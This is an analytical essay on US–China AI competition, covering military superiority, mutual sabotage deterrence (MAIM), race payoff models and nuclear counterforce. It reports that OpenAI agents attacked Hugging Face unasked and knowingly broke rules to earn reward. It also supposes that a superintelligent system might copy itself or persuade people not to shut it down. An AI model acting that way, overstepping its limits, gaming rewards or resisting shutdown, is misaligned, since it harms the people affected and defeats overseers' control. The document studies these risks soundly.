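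Supporters of superiority can reply that weakness might have been worse in each of these cases. Nobody can count the wars that strong armies have prevented, and Egypt limited its aims in 1973 partly because Israel was strong. This is fair, but it supports only moderate superiority. In the island example, cutting the attacker's chance of success from one half to one fifth is enough to prevent the war, so cutting it to zero adds no deterrence and may take weapons that frighten the other government much more.

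### If one side stops and the other does not

President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026). Elliot Leavy endorsed this view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). If China keeps developing AI whatever the United States does, American restraint would change who leads without making the technology any less dangerous.

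There is good evidence that China is not about to stop pursuing military AI. The Chinese army has plans for "intelligentization", and according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), it already buys commercial AI and uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. When an American suggested slowing down, the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

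But each government can use the other's behaviour as evidence. A Chinese planner who reads Hegseth's phrase "the AI arms race" has the same evidence about the United States that Hegseth has about China. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related objection that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps create the dangerous world the description assumes. If both governments would prefer that neither raced, each might be racing only because it expects the other to. The American reply is that it would be reckless to test this by stopping first.

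Governments can do many things to make AI safer without stopping its development. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about a ten-to-one advantage in computing power, and that the concrete measures safety advocates want would have an effect of perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. Cutting a tenfold advantage by 2 per cent would leave it at 9.8 to one, so the United States would still be far ahead in computing power.

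Safety rules may reduce America's lead in time more than its lead in computing power. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are only "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, despite the large gap in computing power. A rule that delayed every American model by three months would use up much of such a lead, even if following it took almost no computing power.

Rivals' refusal to stop developing military AI is only a reason to keep up with them. To justify seeking dominance, supporters also have to show that a close race is dangerous in itself or that it matters who wins.

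### Why a democracy should lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence differs from military technologies such as stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles. He thinks a country can fall behind in those and make up for it elsewhere, but that automated researchers could make decades of military progress in a few years. His main example of such a lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition, whose technology he puts 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones.

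Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, and would even overcome an opponent's nuclear deterrent. The Gulf War only partly supports this claim. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition bombed its army for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition lost so few troops because its advanced weapons let it exploit the mistakes of a badly trained army. Better technology alone might have achieved less against skilled opponents.

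The outcome matters so much to Aschenbrenner because he thinks superintelligence could let a dictator rule indefinitely. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse orders or join a coup. Robots programmed to obey would remove that danger. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know which values are right, and favours democracy because it lets people experiment and correct their errors.

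A large lead would also make the technology safer, in his view. With a two-year lead over China, American developers could pause for six months to fix a dangerous system, which they would not dare to do with a lead of only two months. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

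Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), but gave the leading role to a coalition of democracies. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with every country that supported its strategy, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than competing.

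Aschenbrenner and Amodei both have money at stake. Aschenbrenner founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University, and Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers that chip restrictions hold back. Their arguments could still be right, but neither man is a neutral judge of whether the United States should build AI quickly and keep chips from China.

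Aschenbrenner's chapter doesn't show that an elected government with no rivals would be safe. He himself writes that it will be hard "for anyone to resist the terrible temptation to use this power". Voters can remove a president only if soldiers and police would refuse to help one who had lost an election and wanted to stay. An obedient robot army would weaken that check in the United States as well as in China.

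To address this danger, Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a court or legal panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that the United States should ban their use against its own people. These rules would protect Americans much better than foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections and can rarely rely on American courts. Countries that join his coalition would benefit from keeping full authority over their own affairs.

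Bauschard asks what it means to "lead in AI". The United States might have the best models while China has more robots in its factories and uses AI in more of its government offices. Drones need minerals, engineers and assembly lines as well as software. Anthropic accepts that China could overcome a deficit in models by adopting AI faster, but it also expects better models to speed up research on chips and materials, so that a lead in software would spread to other technologies. How quickly it spreads matters because a country that designs a better drone still has to build it in large numbers.

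### Amodei's change of pace

In January 2026 Amodei repeated the argument for democratic leadership in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he imagines AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He opposed giving China's AI industry "a giant boost" by selling it advanced chips, but also asked for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In June he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. Members of the coalition he proposed would share chips with each other, refuse them to adversaries and defend one another with AI. He hoped the whole world would eventually join.

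Amodei's tone changed in September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet.

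His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators permanent access to their work. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

This changes the case for dominance less than it may seem. Amodei still wants the United States to lead, and would let American companies slow down by no more than their lead. Bauschard quotes his warning that if they slowed more than that, Chinese projects could pass them and "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also still supports restrictions on chips for China.

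Amodei no longer believes that the leader should always go as fast as it can. He now fears that companies will improve their models faster than they can make them safe, while Hegseth considers delay more dangerous than imperfect alignment. Their policies are partly compatible. Hegseth wants each model within 30 days of its release, which would still be possible if companies released models less often.

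Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But if the American lead is only several months, the democracies cannot slow down by that much and stay in front unless they first widen the lead or China slows down too. Anthropic believes that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could widen the American lead to 12 to 24 months. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. But the larger American advantage in chips has so far produced only a short lead in models, so Anthropic's prediction might be wrong.

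Getting China to slow down may be no easier. Its leaders would be agreeing to go slower while the United States kept both its lead and its restrictions on their chips, and they are more likely to object to those terms than to being criticized. A freelance policy adviser complained in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that Amodei could not call China "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential" and expect it to negotiate. This seems too strong, since Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed a major arms treaty with it four years later.

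### Protecting allies

The United States has promised to help defend its NATO allies in Europe, as well as Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. These promises are a reason to want more than equality with rivals. To defend Japan or Estonia, American forces would have to fight thousands of miles from home and close to the enemy's bases, where equal forces might well lose.

Protection by a strong ally may also limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division from South Korea, the South Korean government secretly began working on a nuclear bomb. It stopped under American pressure and continued to rely on American protection. If AI shifted the military balance in Asia towards China, South Korea and Japan might reconsider going without nuclear weapons.

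Hegseth mentions allies as a source of "access, capabilities, investments, and insights", but does not discuss what the United States owes them. Amodei comes closer to doing so by proposing mutual defence, in which the coalition's members would share intelligence and together produce enough AI-run cyber defences and drones.

Relying on American protection would make allies dependent on the United States. In 1956 Britain and France sent troops to seize the Suez Canal from Egypt, and the United States forced Britain to withdraw by refusing to support the pound. An ally whose air defences ran on American chips and software would find it even harder to refuse an American demand. Defenders of American leadership can answer that the ally would still be safer than if it faced China or Russia alone, which is probably true of Estonia. But Amodei also wants countries to see clearly what they would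 lose by staying outside his coalition, so a member that fell out with the United States could not easily leave.

Allies also need to believe that the protector will fight. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and France built its own nuclear weapons. Unlike a better drone, a missile defence that protected New York would remove that doubt, but it could also take away a rival's second-strike capability. The promise to protect allies therefore pushes the United States further towards absolute military advantage than defending its own territory does.

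### From staying ahead to being unchallengeable

Hegseth writes that the United States must "stay ahead", and elsewhere that it must "maintain overmatch". American officers use *overmatch* for a superiority that leaves an opponent unable to respond effectively. This is close to absolute military advantage, though they usually apply the term to a battle or a type of weapon rather than a whole war. In April 2026 the Air Force promised "decisive decision advantage over near-peer adversaries", according to the U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*.

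Deterrence does not require absolute military advantage. A defender only has to convince an attacker that the attack would fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. From the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces, and neither attacked the other. Britain could deter an invasion of its own territory with a few submarines, even though it lacks absolute military advantage.

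A government that wants only to deter its rival can end up seeking more than deterrence. It doesn't know exactly how capable the rival's AI is, so it adds a margin for safety, and the rival responds by adding its own. Planners can count drones, tanks and warheads through satellite images or inspections, which gives them some idea of when to stop. A model's abilities are much harder to observe, and they can change within weeks.

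With very advanced AI, seeking a lead for safety may be inseparable from seeking dominance. Aschenbrenner recommends a lead of about two years to give developers time to be careful, but he also writes that a couple of years' lead on superintelligence "would mean complete dominance". If he is right on both points, the lead he considers safe would also enable the United States to overpower China. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months raises a milder form of the same problem, since Amodei thinks a three-year gap would be like that between Marines and swordsmen. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good, but Chinese generals would still have to plan for the chance that Aschenbrenner is right.

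Aschenbrenner himself expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous" while the outcome is uncertain, because each side will want to disable the other's data centres before falling hopelessly behind. He proposes that the United States offer the deal as soon as its victory is certain. For this to work, China would have to refrain from attacking until then, and afterwards trust a state that no longer needed its consent.

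The problem is smaller if AI improves more slowly, or if a lead in software takes years to turn into weapons. A two-year lead would then be useful but not decisive. The United States could limit its aim by naming the tasks its forces must be able to perform, such as stopping an invasion of an ally, and the abilities it does not want, such as tracking every Chinese submarine. Hegseth does neither. He tells his officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how far it helps with missions, but they could not use those measures to judge when the American lead had become large enough.

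## The case for denying a monopoly to everyone

A government that cannot tell when its lead is large enough might approach a monopoly on superintelligence without deciding to seek one. Several writers think no government should hold such a monopoly, but they disagree about how to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states should agree not to race for superintelligence and check that the others comply.

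Both proposals are narrower than China's request. They concern superintelligence rather than military superiority in general, so a state could accept either and still try to build the best drones in the world.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

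1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully. Nor could they be sure that it would keep control of the system.
3. They would therefore spy on its AI projects and threaten to disable any that endangered their survival.
4. The largest AI projects are easy to damage, so the threat is believable.
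5. A state that expects sabotage has little to gain from trying for a monopoly, so it holds back.

The clearest trigger for action is an "intelligence recursion", the term Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* for AI research done entirely by AI systems rather than by people with AI's help. Superintelligence might follow soon afterwards, so rivals would have to act before it existed.

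They would respond in stages, starting with espionage, which intelligence agencies carry out anyway. If their spies found a dangerous project, they could secretly corrupt a training run, so that months of computing produced a useless model. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons. The last stage would be a physical attack on the data centre, for instance with missiles. Escalating slowly would give the other government a chance to stop at each stage.

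Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could protect themselves better, but doing so would take time and money away from competing.

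Each side holds back from superintelligence because it expects to lose its investment. Each also has good reason to avoid missile strikes while quieter sabotage might work, since attacking a nuclear power's territory could start a war. This arrangement lasts only if both sides stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to harden their AI projects so much that rivals would see the hardening as a drastic escalation. Similarly, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left the United States and the Soviet Union open to each other's missiles.

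Mutual assured destruction deters an attack by threatening to punish it afterward, whereas the sabotage in MAIM would stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon, which escalated over time. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and in 2025 American aircraft bombed its enrichment plants. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both have them, so airstrikes on each other's AI projects would be far more dangerous.

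### Whether the threat would work

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state is essentially no worse off if a rival sabotages its AI project than if it gives the project up, since it loses the project either way. If sabotage would succeed six times out of ten, a state that carried on would still have four chances in ten of reaching superintelligence, whereas giving up would leave it with none. The threat therefore deters only if a failed attempt leaves a state worse off than never trying. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, makes a similar objection.

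Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can do good even if the rival carries on. It can steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and divert its money from research to protection. A government that hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate also reveals its intentions, and other states could then consider "sober next steps". This claim is weaker than saying that the threat would deter every state from seeking a monopoly. It makes sabotage a way to delay a monopoly, and leaves open what happens if the rival is willing to accept these setbacks.

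A threat also works better if the other side knows what will trigger it. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states would need clear red lines that they can monitor and are able and willing to enforce. Several critics say that MAIM has no usable red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence recursion is one, and that a threat doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that line lies.

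The cyberattack is an easier case, though, because everyone would notice when the American power grid failed. AI is taking over research gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now depends so much on coding agents. If they are right, a government that wanted to enforce the red line would struggle to tell when its rival had crossed it.

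Abecassis worries that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise the opposite doubt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the paper questions whether any country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Sabotage therefore makes sense only if AI improves fast enough to give one state a decisive lead but slowly enough for the others to stop that state, and nobody knows whether it will.

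Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also suspect that governments would not see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology is the job of intelligence agencies and cyber commands. So the agencies would have plans ready, but a president or party leader would still have to approve an attack on a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

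A saboteur also has to know where the rival's project is and how far it has got, a difficulty that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep the technology from criminals and terrorists, but insecure enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. It is hard to see how a company could design security like that on purpose.

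Developers may also stop needing the huge data centres that make sabotage possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that bombing a data centre does not undo improvements in algorithms and chips, which keep reducing the hardware a given model requires. If developers learn to train a model across many small sites, there may be no single building to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to slow AI down rather than stop it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja, too, hope only that sabotage will give states some years to set up a more stable system based on verification.

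Escalation is the most serious objection. Rehman and his co-authors warn that a government might attack too early because of poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this could happen. AI systems may become so good at repairing their owners' security flaws that cyberattacks stop working, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data centre might then fire on that data centre.

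Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race rather than from their proposal. They argue that states would fear a rival's superintelligence anyway, and that agreed stages of response are safer than improvised ones. They are probably right about the second point. But under an open policy of sabotage, governments would come to expect it and might mistake an ordinary power failure for an attack.

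Rehman and his co-authors also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for total dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence. Existing law gives this view little support, because the UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand what is at stake.

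Two of the three RAND critics have proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour making the AI industry more resilient over joining an all-out race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work.

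Hendrycks and Khoja recommend nearly the opposite of resilience. A rival gains little from attacking an industry that would survive, so resilience should make a crisis calmer, but it would also make a bid for monopoly harder to stop. Staying vulnerable is therefore better advice if the winner of the race would gain lasting control over everyone else, and resilience is better otherwise.

### The assumptions behind a race

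Katzke and Futerman do not try to prove that superintelligence would be decisive or uncontrollable. They accept what supporters of a race believe and argue that it makes racing unwise. Their starting assumptions are these:

- Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Its military power would have to leap ahead rather than grow gradually, and the leap would have to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
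- States behave rationally and care above all about their own survival.
- States understand what superintelligence could do.

The United States would have less to fear from coming second without the first assumption, and no reason to expect its rivals to race without the others. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from the same assumptions, and a state would have to get past each in turn.

The first danger is war. A rational Chinese government that understood superintelligence would see an American project to build it as a threat to China's existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack, and reject each. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project that size would be visible in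 its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

Spying makes the American position worse. If China can steal the research, the United States pays for a lead it does not keep. Soviet spies obtained important information even from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Security strong enough to prevent such theft would give China more reason to use force.

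If the project survives, its developers may lose control of what they have built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes losing control both more harmful and more likely. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. To be decisive, it would also have to outclass every other advanced AI system, which suggests that it had improved very quickly. Its developers would have had little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

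If they do keep control, whoever commands the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, has as great an advantage over other Americans as the United States has over China. That makes a successful coup much easier. People usually want the United States to win because it is a democracy, so the risk of a coup undermines the purpose of the race.

Katzke and Futerman argue that rival states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. This is their reply to supporters of racing, who might accept all the points above and still say that no state can safely stop first. In their model, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p*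 + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. With these scores, restraint could make sense even if inspections were far from perfect.

Katzke and Futerman chose the scores, and the result depends heavily on giving a lone racer only 2. Aschenbrenner expects the United States to win safely if it is far enough ahead, so he would give a lone racer more than 10. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. But to defend that score, he has to explain why China would not attack, why the system would stay under control and why its operators would not seize power.

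They also give an example of a cautious government that would race anyway. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it races, and a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if it stops, which it considers equally disastrous. Racing then looks like the smaller risk. But if racing also carried a 20 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, its total risk would rise to 28 per cent, and stopping would be safer. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would also make stopping safer, even without the risk of war.

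### Whether anyone has to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a similar critique. They identify four assumptions their opponents make: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that other states are racing or will race. They argue that racing is too dangerous even if all four hold. They then question whether the advantage would be decisive and whether anyone else is racing.

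They list five catastrophes that AI might cause, each as bad as the death of at least 100 million people:

- Misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, takes power for itself.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A state starts a preventive war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand decisions over to AI until they can no longer take them back.

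Technical research on alignment would remove only the danger of misaligned AI. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, treaties and changes in institutions, and a race would not leave enough time to make them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of an AI race would gain the absolute military advantage it sought. A state with the thirtieth generation of a technology might overwhelm one with the fifteenth, but probably not one with the twenty-ninth. Getting far ahead is hard if rivals can steal models. AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, and only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

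They express the argument in a series of payoff tables. In the last table that deals only with racing, a state scores 3 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a state with these scores never does worse by racing and does better if its rival races, so any doubt about whether the rival will hold back would favour racing.

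Their case therefore depends on two further claims, that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint safety research, and that a state's choice affects what its rival does. If the United States holds back, China has less reason to fear an American monopoly and is less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no such certainty exists.

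Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes a race between the leading AI powers that is "likely to intensify". But Rendall and colleagues found in October 2026 that China did not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. A secret project, however, would leave much the same public record as no project. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington had repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in a race for survival. China's plans for intelligentization show that it wants better military AI, but that is a different aim from reaching superintelligence first.

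Rendall and colleagues identify three ways an American race for superintelligence could go wrong. First, the United States might be overtaken, since at most one country can win and an American race might provoke a Chinese effort that would not otherwise have existed. Second, the race might lead to war, partly because AI is so hard to measure that two rivals could both believe they would win. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. The third risk is losing control of AI, which has no close precedent in earlier arms races.

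### Losing control as a cost of racing

When Britain built more battleships than Germany before 1914, it did not have to worry that the ships would act on their own. A state that won a race to superintelligence might be unable to control the system it had built.

AI could escape control without being hostile or conscious. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that comes close to what they want, and it may learn to earn the reward in ways they did not intend. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as evidence that systems already knowingly break rules to earn a reward. Those agents were far from superintelligent. A superintelligent system might copy itself to other computers or persuade people not to switch it off, because being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goals, whatever they were.

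Nobody can say how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. This shows that the worry is common in the field, but AI researchers have no proven ability to forecast the danger.

It is easier to show that racing would increase the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a race that doubles the speed of AI development. Safety researchers then have half as much time to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. Testing also becomes much less useful, because a company that discovers that its new model deceives people gains little from knowing this unless it is willing to delay the release, and a race discourages delay.

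Supporters of racing can reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that AI itself may soon do much of the safety research. Slowing AI would then slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that advanced models help, but companies in a fierce race have strong reasons to assign most of their human and AI researchers to making models more powerful. The reply would be stronger if companies committed a fixed share of their researchers' work to safety and kept to it under pressure.

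Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead to work on safety succeeds only if the government cares about alignment, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They suggest that countries share methods of keeping AI under control, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could share methods of controlling AI in the same way, without waiting for an agreement.

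### If the advantage is large but not decisive

If superintelligence gave its owner much better weapons and a faster-growing economy, but rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, states would have less reason to race, because one that came second would survive and might catch up. The dangers that *The Manhattan Trap* derives from a decisive advantage would also change.

War would become less likely and MAIM less credible, because few governments would attack a nuclear power to prevent something they could live with. But both conclusions depend on what the rival believes, and American talk of complete dominance could make China fear even a project that could never disarm it.

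Part of the argument about control would also fail, because the system would no longer have to improve extremely fast, and if it escaped it might be unable to defeat a great power's armed forces. But it could still do enormous damage. The slower dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, such as people gradually handing decisions over to AI, don't require a decisive advantage.

Denying every state a monopoly would hardly change the danger to democracy, because an obedient army of machines could keep a president in office illegally even if it were too weak to disarm China.

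The table below shows how changing the scores in Katzke and Futerman's model affects the argument as a whole. The column for a decisive advantage uses their scores. The scores for a large but not decisive advantage are invented for illustration, and the last column is a weighted average of the two.

| Result for one state | Decisive advantage | Large but not decisive | One-in-five chance of being decisive |
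|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 2 | 11 | 9.2 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 8 | 6.6 |
| How sure it must be of its rival before holding back pays | 11 per cent | Holding back never pays | 76 per cent |

If everyone knew that the advantage would not be decisive, each state would do better to race, whatever the other did, as in many ordinary arms races, and the internal critique would fail. If there were a one-in-five chance that the advantage would be decisive, each state would still prefer that both held back, but before holding back itself it would have to be about 76 per cent sure that its rival would do the same, instead of 11 per cent. Someone who expected AI to escape control even without a decisive advantage would score racing lower, and might find that holding back was the better choice.

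*The Manhattan Trap* is therefore a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to bring complete dominance, but a poor one to Hegseth, who does not mention superintelligence in his memorandum. Katzke and Futerman accept this limit, saying that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead over China without racing for superintelligence. But the two aims may require the same companies, chips and data centres, so a Chinese analyst looking at satellite photographs of a new data centre in Texas would have to guess which aim the United States was pursuing.

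## Whether AI could defeat a nuclear-armed rival

A state has no absolute advantage over a great power that can still destroy its cities. To gain one, it would have to reduce the retaliation it expected to a level it could bear, which would not require eliminating every enemy warhead. Patell and Guest think this would require a series of demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They report that another researcher, Coates, thinks sole possession of powerful AI is therefore unlikely to bring a decisive strategic advantage. In February 2026 they listed Coates's manuscript as forthcoming.

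North Korea shows that a small nuclear arsenal can help protect a weak country from a much stronger one. The political scientist James Fearon discusses this example in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter of the collection from Perry World House and RAND. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a great power's attack. Today North Korea's nuclear weapons keep it fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has not persuaded it to give them up, despite having a far larger arsenal.

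Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The stronger side can lose if it cares less about the outcome. AI that made a country immensely rich would not change this unless it also took away the rival's ability to threaten nuclear war. It might do so by finding submarines, tracking mobile launchers, shooting down missiles or cutting commanders off from their weapons.

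### Why arsenals may already be less safe

The idea that technology threatens nuclear arsenals predates the current interest in AI. States have traditionally protected their arsenals by hardening missile silos with enough concrete and steel to withstand a nearby explosion, and by hiding submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientists Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that both methods were failing. In Lieber's summary, more accurate weapons had undercut hardening, and a revolution in remote sensing had undercut concealment.

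Accuracy matters so much because the pressure from an explosion falls steeply with distance. Halving the distance by which a warhead misses a silo improves the chance of destroying it about as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. But in an earlier article, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, they pointed out that Russia, China and Pakistan could also obtain the technology behind these gains in accuracy.

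China has long looked like the most exposed of the large nuclear powers. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018), some Western scholars thought an American first strike might destroy all of China's nuclear weapons, and some Chinese strategists feared the same. China's arsenal has since grown quickly, but *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that China has relied heavily on silos for its new missiles, so its forces remain much more vulnerable than their numbers suggest.

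CSIS also points to two attacks in June 2025. Israel greatly reduced Iran's ability to fire ballistic missiles in retaliation, and Ukraine hit Russian strategic bombers at their airfields. These attacks show that a well-prepared enemy can find and destroy weapons deep inside a country. Neither came close to a disarming strike, though. Iran still fired several hundred missiles at Israel, and a few nuclear warheads among them would have been catastrophic. Ukraine's drones did not hit Russia's submarines or land-based missiles.

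### Finding submarines

A missile submarine on patrol is the hardest target. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, explained why in their interview with Rodriguez for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Seawater is almost opaque to radar and other electromagnetic waves, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound travels far underwater, but the ocean distorts it, and modern submarines are very quiet compared with the noise around them. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other.

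Even a good sighting of a submarine is soon out of date. After a day at 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles, an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles.

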